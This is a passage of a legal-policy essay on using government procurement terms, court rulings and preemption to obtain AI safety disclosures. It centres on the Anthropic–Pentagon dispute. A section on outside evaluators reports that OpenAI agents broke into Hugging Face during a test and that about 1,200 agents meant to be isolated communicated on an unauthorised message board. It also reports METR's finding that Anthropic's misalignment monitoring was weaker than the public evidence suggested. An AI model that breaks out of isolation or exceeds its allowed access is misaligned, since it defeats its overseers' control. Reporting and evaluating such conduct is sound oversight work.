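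In practice customers may leave anyway. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in fear or confusion after the February announcements, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they lasted, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it simpler to remove a model everywhere than to prove that no Pentagon project uses it. The developer in the example might therefore accept a legally doubtful disclosure term to avoid losing customers, long before a court could rule on it.

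Hegseth's alternative threat was to use the Defense Production Act. If officials used the Act to order a developer to hand over test results, that would be a direct command, and the developer could demand compelled-speech review. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

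### Whether vendors will say less about safety

Amodei's emails to Michael contained the kind of safety information a buyer should want. He explained that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A vendor who heard about that exchange could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to mention its model's weaknesses, or at least not to write them down.

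Several groups made this argument in court. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. Thirty-eight people working on AI at large companies wrote that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong. These were predictions from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and nobody has measured whether vendors have become less frank. Lin accepted, and the government did not dispute, that the measures would deter an ordinary speaker.

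On Katsas's account of the case, a vendor can warn the Pentagon about its model, publish essays about the danger and keep its contracts, provided that it accepts the terms. But the most useful warning a vendor can give is often that its model is unsafe for a particular job. It has less reason to give that warning if it must then permit the job or risk a security designation.

In April 2026, while Anthropic was suing the government, it still briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model before making it available outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. A small company that depends on one military contract would find it harder to be as open. Agencies could reduce the fear of retaliation by promising in the contract to treat a good-faith warning only as information about the product, and by limiting the penalty for refusing a disclosure term to the loss of that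 contract.

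## Limits outside free-speech law, and how much information buyers obtain

A disclosure term that satisfies the First Amendment can still be unlawful if the official who wrote it lacked the power to impose it. Even a lawful term may lead to very little disclosure if the vendor doesn't know the answer or the agency has to keep it secret.

### Presidential power over contractors

An agency has ordinary authority to ask about a product it is buying. In the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, Congress also told the White House budget office to ensure that federal AI contracts address privacy, civil rights and data security. A president who wanted disclosures about a contractor's whole business would need broader authority, and would probably turn to the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. Its stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system"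 for federal purchasing, and the president may set policies he or she considers necessary to carry out the Act.

The leading case on how far this power goes is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). During the inflation of the 1970s, President Jimmy Carter required companies with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they followed his wage and price guidelines, which were voluntary for everyone else. The full D.C. Circuit looked for a close connection between the order and the goals of economy and efficiency in procurement. It upheld the order because companies that held down their prices would charge the government less. The judges added that their decision did not give the president a "blank check".

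President Biden tested the limits of the Act twice. In 2021 he ordered contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, on the theory that healthier workers would make contractors more efficient. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against him. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act is meant to make the purchasing system efficient and does not let a president regulate contractors' employees on the ground that healthy employees work better. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate but vacated its opinion as moot after Biden withdrew the order.

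The other order set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it later that year. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the Ninth Circuit treated the "economy and efficiency" language as "precatory", a statement of aims that grants no power, and found nothing else in the Act that authorised a minimum wage.

In February 2025 the Fifth Circuit sided with Biden on the $15 minimum wage for federal contractors, adding to a growing split, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fifth Cir. Backs Biden $15 Contractor Wage, Adding to Split* (2025). Under the court's two-part test, described in Schwabe's *Fifth Circuit Reverses Injunction on Federal Contractor Minimum Wage*, the president must believe that a policy is necessary to carry out some provision of the Act, and the policy must be objectively compatible with the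 Act. The Fifth Circuit (2025) noted that presidents of both parties had relied on the Act. It also refused to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive decisions of great economic or political importance. Inside Government Contracts' *Fifth Circuit Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight Over Federal Contract Worker* (2025) reports that the judges thought this doctrine should not extend to "proprietary, as opposed to regulatory, authority".

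That opinion is no longer precedent. President Trump revoked the wage order in March 2025, and two weeks later the Fifth Circuit vacated its ruling as moot, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Biden*. A disclosure policy that depends on an executive order could end just as quickly.

Suppose a president ordered every company that sells AI to the government to publish a safety framework covering all its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. The president could argue that agencies waste money when they build services on a model that its developer later withdraws as unsafe, and that published frameworks would help them avoid weak developers. A court that followed *Kahn* might accept this, but the link to savings is looser than Carter's, because a private report to the buyer would help it just as much and a model the government never buys has little effect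 on its costs.

The argument would fail on the Ninth Circuit's reading, because the president would need some other statute. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, within that court's territory. States that opposed the wage order argued more broadly, in a brief posted by the Alaska Department of Law (2024), that the Act lets a president organise agencies but not interfere with competition for contracts. They added that a president who invents conditions on federal spending takes over a power of Congress. Biden had also relied on the Act for greenhouse-gas reporting, according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Delivers Boost to Presidential Authority Under the FPASA*. The withdrawn climate rule would therefore have faced the same objections if contractors had sued.

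### Commercial terms and class deviations

Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy ordinary commercial products where they can. Contracts for these products should, as far as practicable, include only terms that implement a law or executive order or are customary among commercial buyers.

The rule gives political neutrality terms a firmer basis than most safety terms. An agency can cite Trump's 2025 executive order when it asks how a vendor avoids ideological bias, but it has no comparable order to cite when it asks whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. To ask about pathogens, it would have to show that commercial buyers ask similar questions or that its need justifies an exception. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that some developers give business customers more information than they publish, which helps with the first option, though few banks are likely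 to ask about pathogens.

Palantir cited the preference for commercial terms in opposing the GSA clause. In comments reported by Will, it called the proposed duties "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices" in the AI market. It also argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a governmentwide rule. Some companies warned that they might have to sell to agencies through contracts outside GSA.

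The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement was worried that GSA's June draft placed the clause at the top of the contract's order of precedence, above the contractor's commercial terms and any agreement it had with the model's developer. This would have made the contractor liable without giving it any new power over the developer. For example, the draft gave a contractor 30 days after award to certify whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition said developers typically don't tell their customers this. It asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate.

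Such a protection would be fair to resellers, but a developer could then easily avoid disclosure by selling only through them, because it could refuse to answer without anyone being in breach. Before the award, the agency would do better to require the reseller to get the developer's written agreement to answer. If the developer refuses, the agency should choose another product.

Another weakness is that GSA used a class deviation, which covers only the contracts of the agency that adopts it and which a new administrator can withdraw without a formal rulemaking. A developer deciding whether to build a reporting system for federal buyers may reasonably wait to see if the clause lasts. The deviation could also face a procedural challenge, because a procurement statute normally requires agencies to publish significant purchasing policies and take comments before applying them. GSA did take comments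 on its drafts, which would help it answer such a challenge.

### States as buyers

States also face preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Preemption usually doesn't apply when a state buys things like any other customer. The Supreme Court set out this exception in two labour cases.

Wisconsin barred companies from state business for three years if they had violated federal labour law three times within five years. The US Supreme Court struck down the policy in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress had left to a federal agency to police. The ban applied whatever the state was buying, and private companies seldom boycott suppliers to enforce labour law.

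The state agency cleaning up Boston Harbor had a narrower aim, which was to keep strikes from delaying work that was under court deadlines. It required contractors on the project to follow a labour agreement that barred strikes, and the Court unanimously upheld this requirement in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A private owner with the same project might have wanted the same agreement, and the requirement ended with the project.

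Lower courts have drawn two alternative tests from the two decisions. A state purchasing rule usually escapes preemption if it serves the state's interest in getting what it pays for, or if it is too narrow to suggest a wider regulatory purpose. A California hospital's request that its vendor report failures of the model its doctors use should pass easily. A law barring every state office from buying from a developer that has ever broken SB 53 looks much more like *Gould*, and would be vulnerable if Congress preempted SB 53.

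Grant conditions get less protection from federal preemption than purchasing conditions. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Court held that federal labour law preempted a California rule that barred employers from using state grant money to argue for or against unions. California was not buying anything from the employers. If Congress preempted state duties on AI developers, the same reasoning could threaten a safety condition on CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, unless the federal statute protected that condition.

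Congress can also preempt state purchasing rules, since the exception only reflects what courts assume Congress intended. So far the main proposals leave those rules alone. The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed that December, directs his advisers to draft a law that would preempt many state AI laws but exempt "State government procurement and use of AI".

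The order's protection for state purchasing applies only to the proposed legislation. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, including any that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment, and it does not exempt state purchasing laws from this list. It also created a Justice Department task force to sue states, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal AI disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws.

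The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets and says the bill preserves "State procurement and use rules". An earlier draft by the same two members, described in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, would have barred for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, but not rules on how people use them.

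A state whose disclosure statute was preempted could try to recover some of the disclosure by contract. The harder question under the FRONTIER Act would be whether "procurement rules" include a ban on buying from developers that don't publish a company-wide safety framework. California would argue that the term covers any purchasing rule. A developer would answer that Congress could not have meant to let a state revive a preempted law by moving it into a contract, and *Gould* would support that argument.

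The bill may change before this matters. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Federal money and state AI laws

The federal government can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. Trump's December 2025 order uses this method against state AI laws, including those that require disclosure.

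The money comes from a $42 billion program for building broadband networks. About $21 billion remained after the first round of proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The order told the Commerce Department to deny, as far as federal law allows, any "non-deployment funds", which pay for things other than building networks, to states with onerous AI laws. It also told agencies to consider reserving other discretionary grants for states that have no such laws or that promise not to enforce them while they receive the money.

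States would rely on limits to Congress's spending power, since they can't easily use *Alliance for Open Society* against a condition that concerns laws rather than anyone's speech. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition must be clear and must relate to the purpose of the money, and under a 2012 decision on Medicaid it can't be coercive. An article in Lawfare notes that the order cites the broadband statute's provisions on approving proposals and using funds, and expresses doubt that they support an AI condition. The order told Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws undermines broadband networks. A commentator in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* read this as an attempt to show that the condition relates to the program.

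Nobody has had to test the argument, because Commerce was slow to release its rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that senators of both parties were still asking for guidance on the non-deployment money at the end of September 2026. An uncertain threat can still discourage a legislature from passing a disclosure law.

California's experience with other terms of the same program shows how hard it is for a state to refuse. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reported that accepting a $1.42 billion grant would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. California took the money in November. It also told the Commerce Department in a letter that the terms were vague and did not override state law, but the administration gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan (2026),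 in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. The dispute does not concern AI laws, but a state with an AI disclosure statute could face the same choice.

### When a vendor gives a false answer

An agency that discovers a false safety report can end the contract or withhold payment. The contractor also risks triple damages under the False Claims Act, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private individuals can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. An engineer who knows her employer hid a failed test from a federal customer therefore has a financial reason to report it.

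The Act has already been applied to technical promises. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to win federal contracts. A promise to test a model in a particular way is similar, because investigators can check it against records.

But the false statement has to matter to the government's decision to pay. In the leading case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a teenager died after being treated by unlicensed and poorly supervised staff at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. The clinic billed Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, without disclosing these problems. The Supreme Court held that such omissions can make a bill fraudulent, but only if they are material. Calling a requirement a condition of payment in the contract isn't enough to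 make a violation material, and the government's continuing to pay after it learns of a violation is strong evidence that the violation was immaterial.

*Escobar* weakens the White House's instruction to label AI disclosure terms as material. If an agency learns that a vendor's system card left out some bad results and renews the contract anyway, the vendor can cite the renewal as evidence that the omission was not material. For the terms to deter such omissions, the agency has to act on the violations it finds, including those by vendors it likes.

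The vendor must also have known that its statement was false, or have recklessly ignored the possibility. A wrong estimate of catastrophic risk will rarely meet that standard if the developer believed it. Triple damages also don't deter vendors that charge very little. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their business products for $1. The penalties for each claim, which run to thousands of dollars, still apply at that price.

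### Why the public may never see the information

Once an agency has a developer's test results, a journalist can ask for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they receive from others. The Supreme Court widened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much money individual shops received from the federal food stamp program. Courts had long required proof of substantial competitive harm before the government could withhold such information. Six Supreme Court justices dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices,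 would still have required genuine harm, because he feared that agencies and companies could otherwise hide almost anything by agreeing to call it confidential.

Unpublished test results fit the majority's definition well, because a developer that shares them with an agency under a confidentiality clause has kept them private and received an assurance of confidentiality. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee harm from disclosure before they withhold a record. This gives journalists an argument for release, but a developer can usually point to some harm to its business.

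Companies can also sue to stop an agency from releasing their information. Chrysler did so in the 1970s over affirmative-action reports that it had to file as a federal contractor. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act permits agencies to withhold information but does not require them to. But a separate criminal law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, and a company can ask a court to review whether a planned release would violate that law.

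The *Argus Leader* majority did not decide whether information stays confidential if the government gives no assurance of privacy. An agency could therefore announce in its solicitation that it will publish certain items, such as the number of confirmed incidents, and promise secrecy only for the rest. A developer that bid on those terms would struggle to claim later that it expected the number to stay private. This approach would be much less useful for classified contracts, since a separate exemption covers national security secrets.

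### Which court hears a challenge

A developer that objects to a disclosure term also has to file in the right court. Claims for money under a federal contract generally go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but has limited power to order other remedies. It can't award money for a First Amendment violation alone, because the amendment does not provide for payment. Constitutional challenges normally go to federal district courts.

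The Supreme Court made the boundary harder to follow in 2025, after the Trump administration ended many grants. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, five justices let the government stop paying teacher-training grants while a lawsuit continued. They reasoned that a district court probably could not order payment under a grant agreement, because such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In August, the Court split a dispute over medical research grants, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett casting the deciding vote on each part. Researchers had to challenge the grant terminations in the Court of Federal Claims but could challenge the policy behind them in a district court.

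The outcome of a challenge to an AI disclosure condition could depend on when the laboratory sues. A laboratory that sues over a policy requiring everyone to report on unreleased models has a good argument for staying in district court. If it signs, refuses to report and loses its grant before suing, the government will argue that the lawsuit is really a claim for money. The laboratory might then need one lawsuit to recover the money and another to get a ruling on the policy. Both Supreme Court decisions were emergency orders with little explanation, and neither involved a free-speech claim, so lower courts have some freedom.

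A company bidding for a contract can also file a bid protest in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing, for example, that a disclosure term departs from commercial practice without justification. It generally has to object before bidding closes, or it loses the right to challenge a defect it could have seen.

### Bargaining power

AI developers don't depend much on federal payments, even though the government is a huge customer for technology. The Defense Department's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling, and Google's other businesses are far larger.

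These figures understate the government's influence. A federal contract reassures other customers, and an exclusion can frighten them, as Anthropic found. The Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its terms can "become de facto rules", according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). A developer that has built a reporting system for the Pentagon could offer the same reports to a hospital at little extra cost.

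But agencies also "need the AI companies," as Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law professor, said in Axios' *AI+ Government*, adding that the government was trying to "jam a lot of policy" into its deals. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a report that military commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. An agency that dependent on a developer can't credibly threaten to drop it over a missing test report.

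Competition could help a buyer that wants disclosure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." He was talking about limits on military use, but the same pressure could lead developers to disclose information. If one leading developer agreed to hand over its dangerous-capability results, an agency could prefer its model, and the others would have a reason to do the same. This would work only if the agency wanted the results enough to accept a higher price or a slightly worse model.

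Many vendors can't supply the information at any price. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says that most contractors use or integrate language models that other companies developed. Claude, for example, reached classified military networks partly through a Palantir system. Tillipman notes that the developer's rights and duties may then depend on its private agreement with the integrator, which the government has not signed.

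An agency can download an open-weight model and test it as thoroughly as it likes without asking permission. It can also see how the model behaves without filters, which few sellers of closed models will allow. But the publisher may not have to tell the agency how the model was trained or what went wrong before release, because GSA's clause exempts suppliers that never handle government data.

The civilian disclosure terms do not cover many of the most dangerous uses of AI because national security systems are exempt. The Pentagon can still negotiate its own disclosure terms, and its size gives it more bargaining power than any other agency. In 2026, however, it used that power to remove developers' restrictions.

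### What outside evaluators obtain by agreement

In late 2026 some developers gave outside researchers more access than any of the contract terms give a federal buyer. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

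The same month, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency relying on GSA's clause would have no clear right to see those examples.

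Evaluators have also looked at internal systems. In August METR reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

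The public learns more from these arrangements than from a confidential report to an agency, and specialists do the testing. However, the developer decides whom to admit and what they may examine, and a developer with something to hide can refuse without losing a sale. A procuring agency could create an incentive to agree by awarding points to bidders that give an evaluator broad access and the right to publish. It could also ask the evaluator to confirm the arrangement each year. The agency would then need fewer experts of its own.

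### The argument over regulation by contract

Tillipman is the best-known critic of what she calls "regulation by contract". She accepts that agencies must negotiate terms, but she thinks questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons belong in public law. A contract binds only its parties, and officials can negotiate it in private. Her main example is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, reached over a few days in February 2026. The company did not publish the full text. After a public backlash, Altman announced new limits on surveillance by posting an internal memo on social media.

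She also doubts that either side can enforce such terms in time. Under ordinary federal contracts, a vendor that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Many AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules and contain only the dispute procedures that the parties negotiated. If the government uses a model in a way the agreement forbids, the harm may be done long before anyone rules on the dispute.

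Disclosure is subject to the same delay. An agency that discovers in the second year of a contract that the developer withheld a report can stop paying, but by then it may have relied on the model for thousands of decisions. In a law school working paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that the public debate over Anthropic and OpenAI missed the government's larger failure to secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys AI through commercial channels. Better contracts could address part of this criticism, which concerns how agencies buy as much as buying itself.

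Defenders of procurement conditions can say that agencies can use contracts now. An agency can ask for test results in its next contract, learn which questions produce useful answers, and revise the questions a year later. The FRONTIER Act would go much further than any purchasing term, requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo annual audits and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But Congress has not passed the bill, and its publication duties would probably face the kind of First Amendment challenge that xAI has brought in California.

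Contracting also lets the government stop using a vendor. An article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical administration in 2029 that wants to stop using xAI's technology because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. If courts protected every vendor from losing business over a refused term, that administration would lose this option too. The same freedom would let an agency drop a developer that won't explain how its model fails.

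Tillipman's objection about secrecy applies better to the Pentagon's agreements than to GSA's clause, whose June draft alone drew more than 75 public comments. Her point about whom contracts bind is harder to answer. Procurement produces no information if a developer sells nothing to the government or an agency decides not to ask. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, whether or not they had a federal contract.
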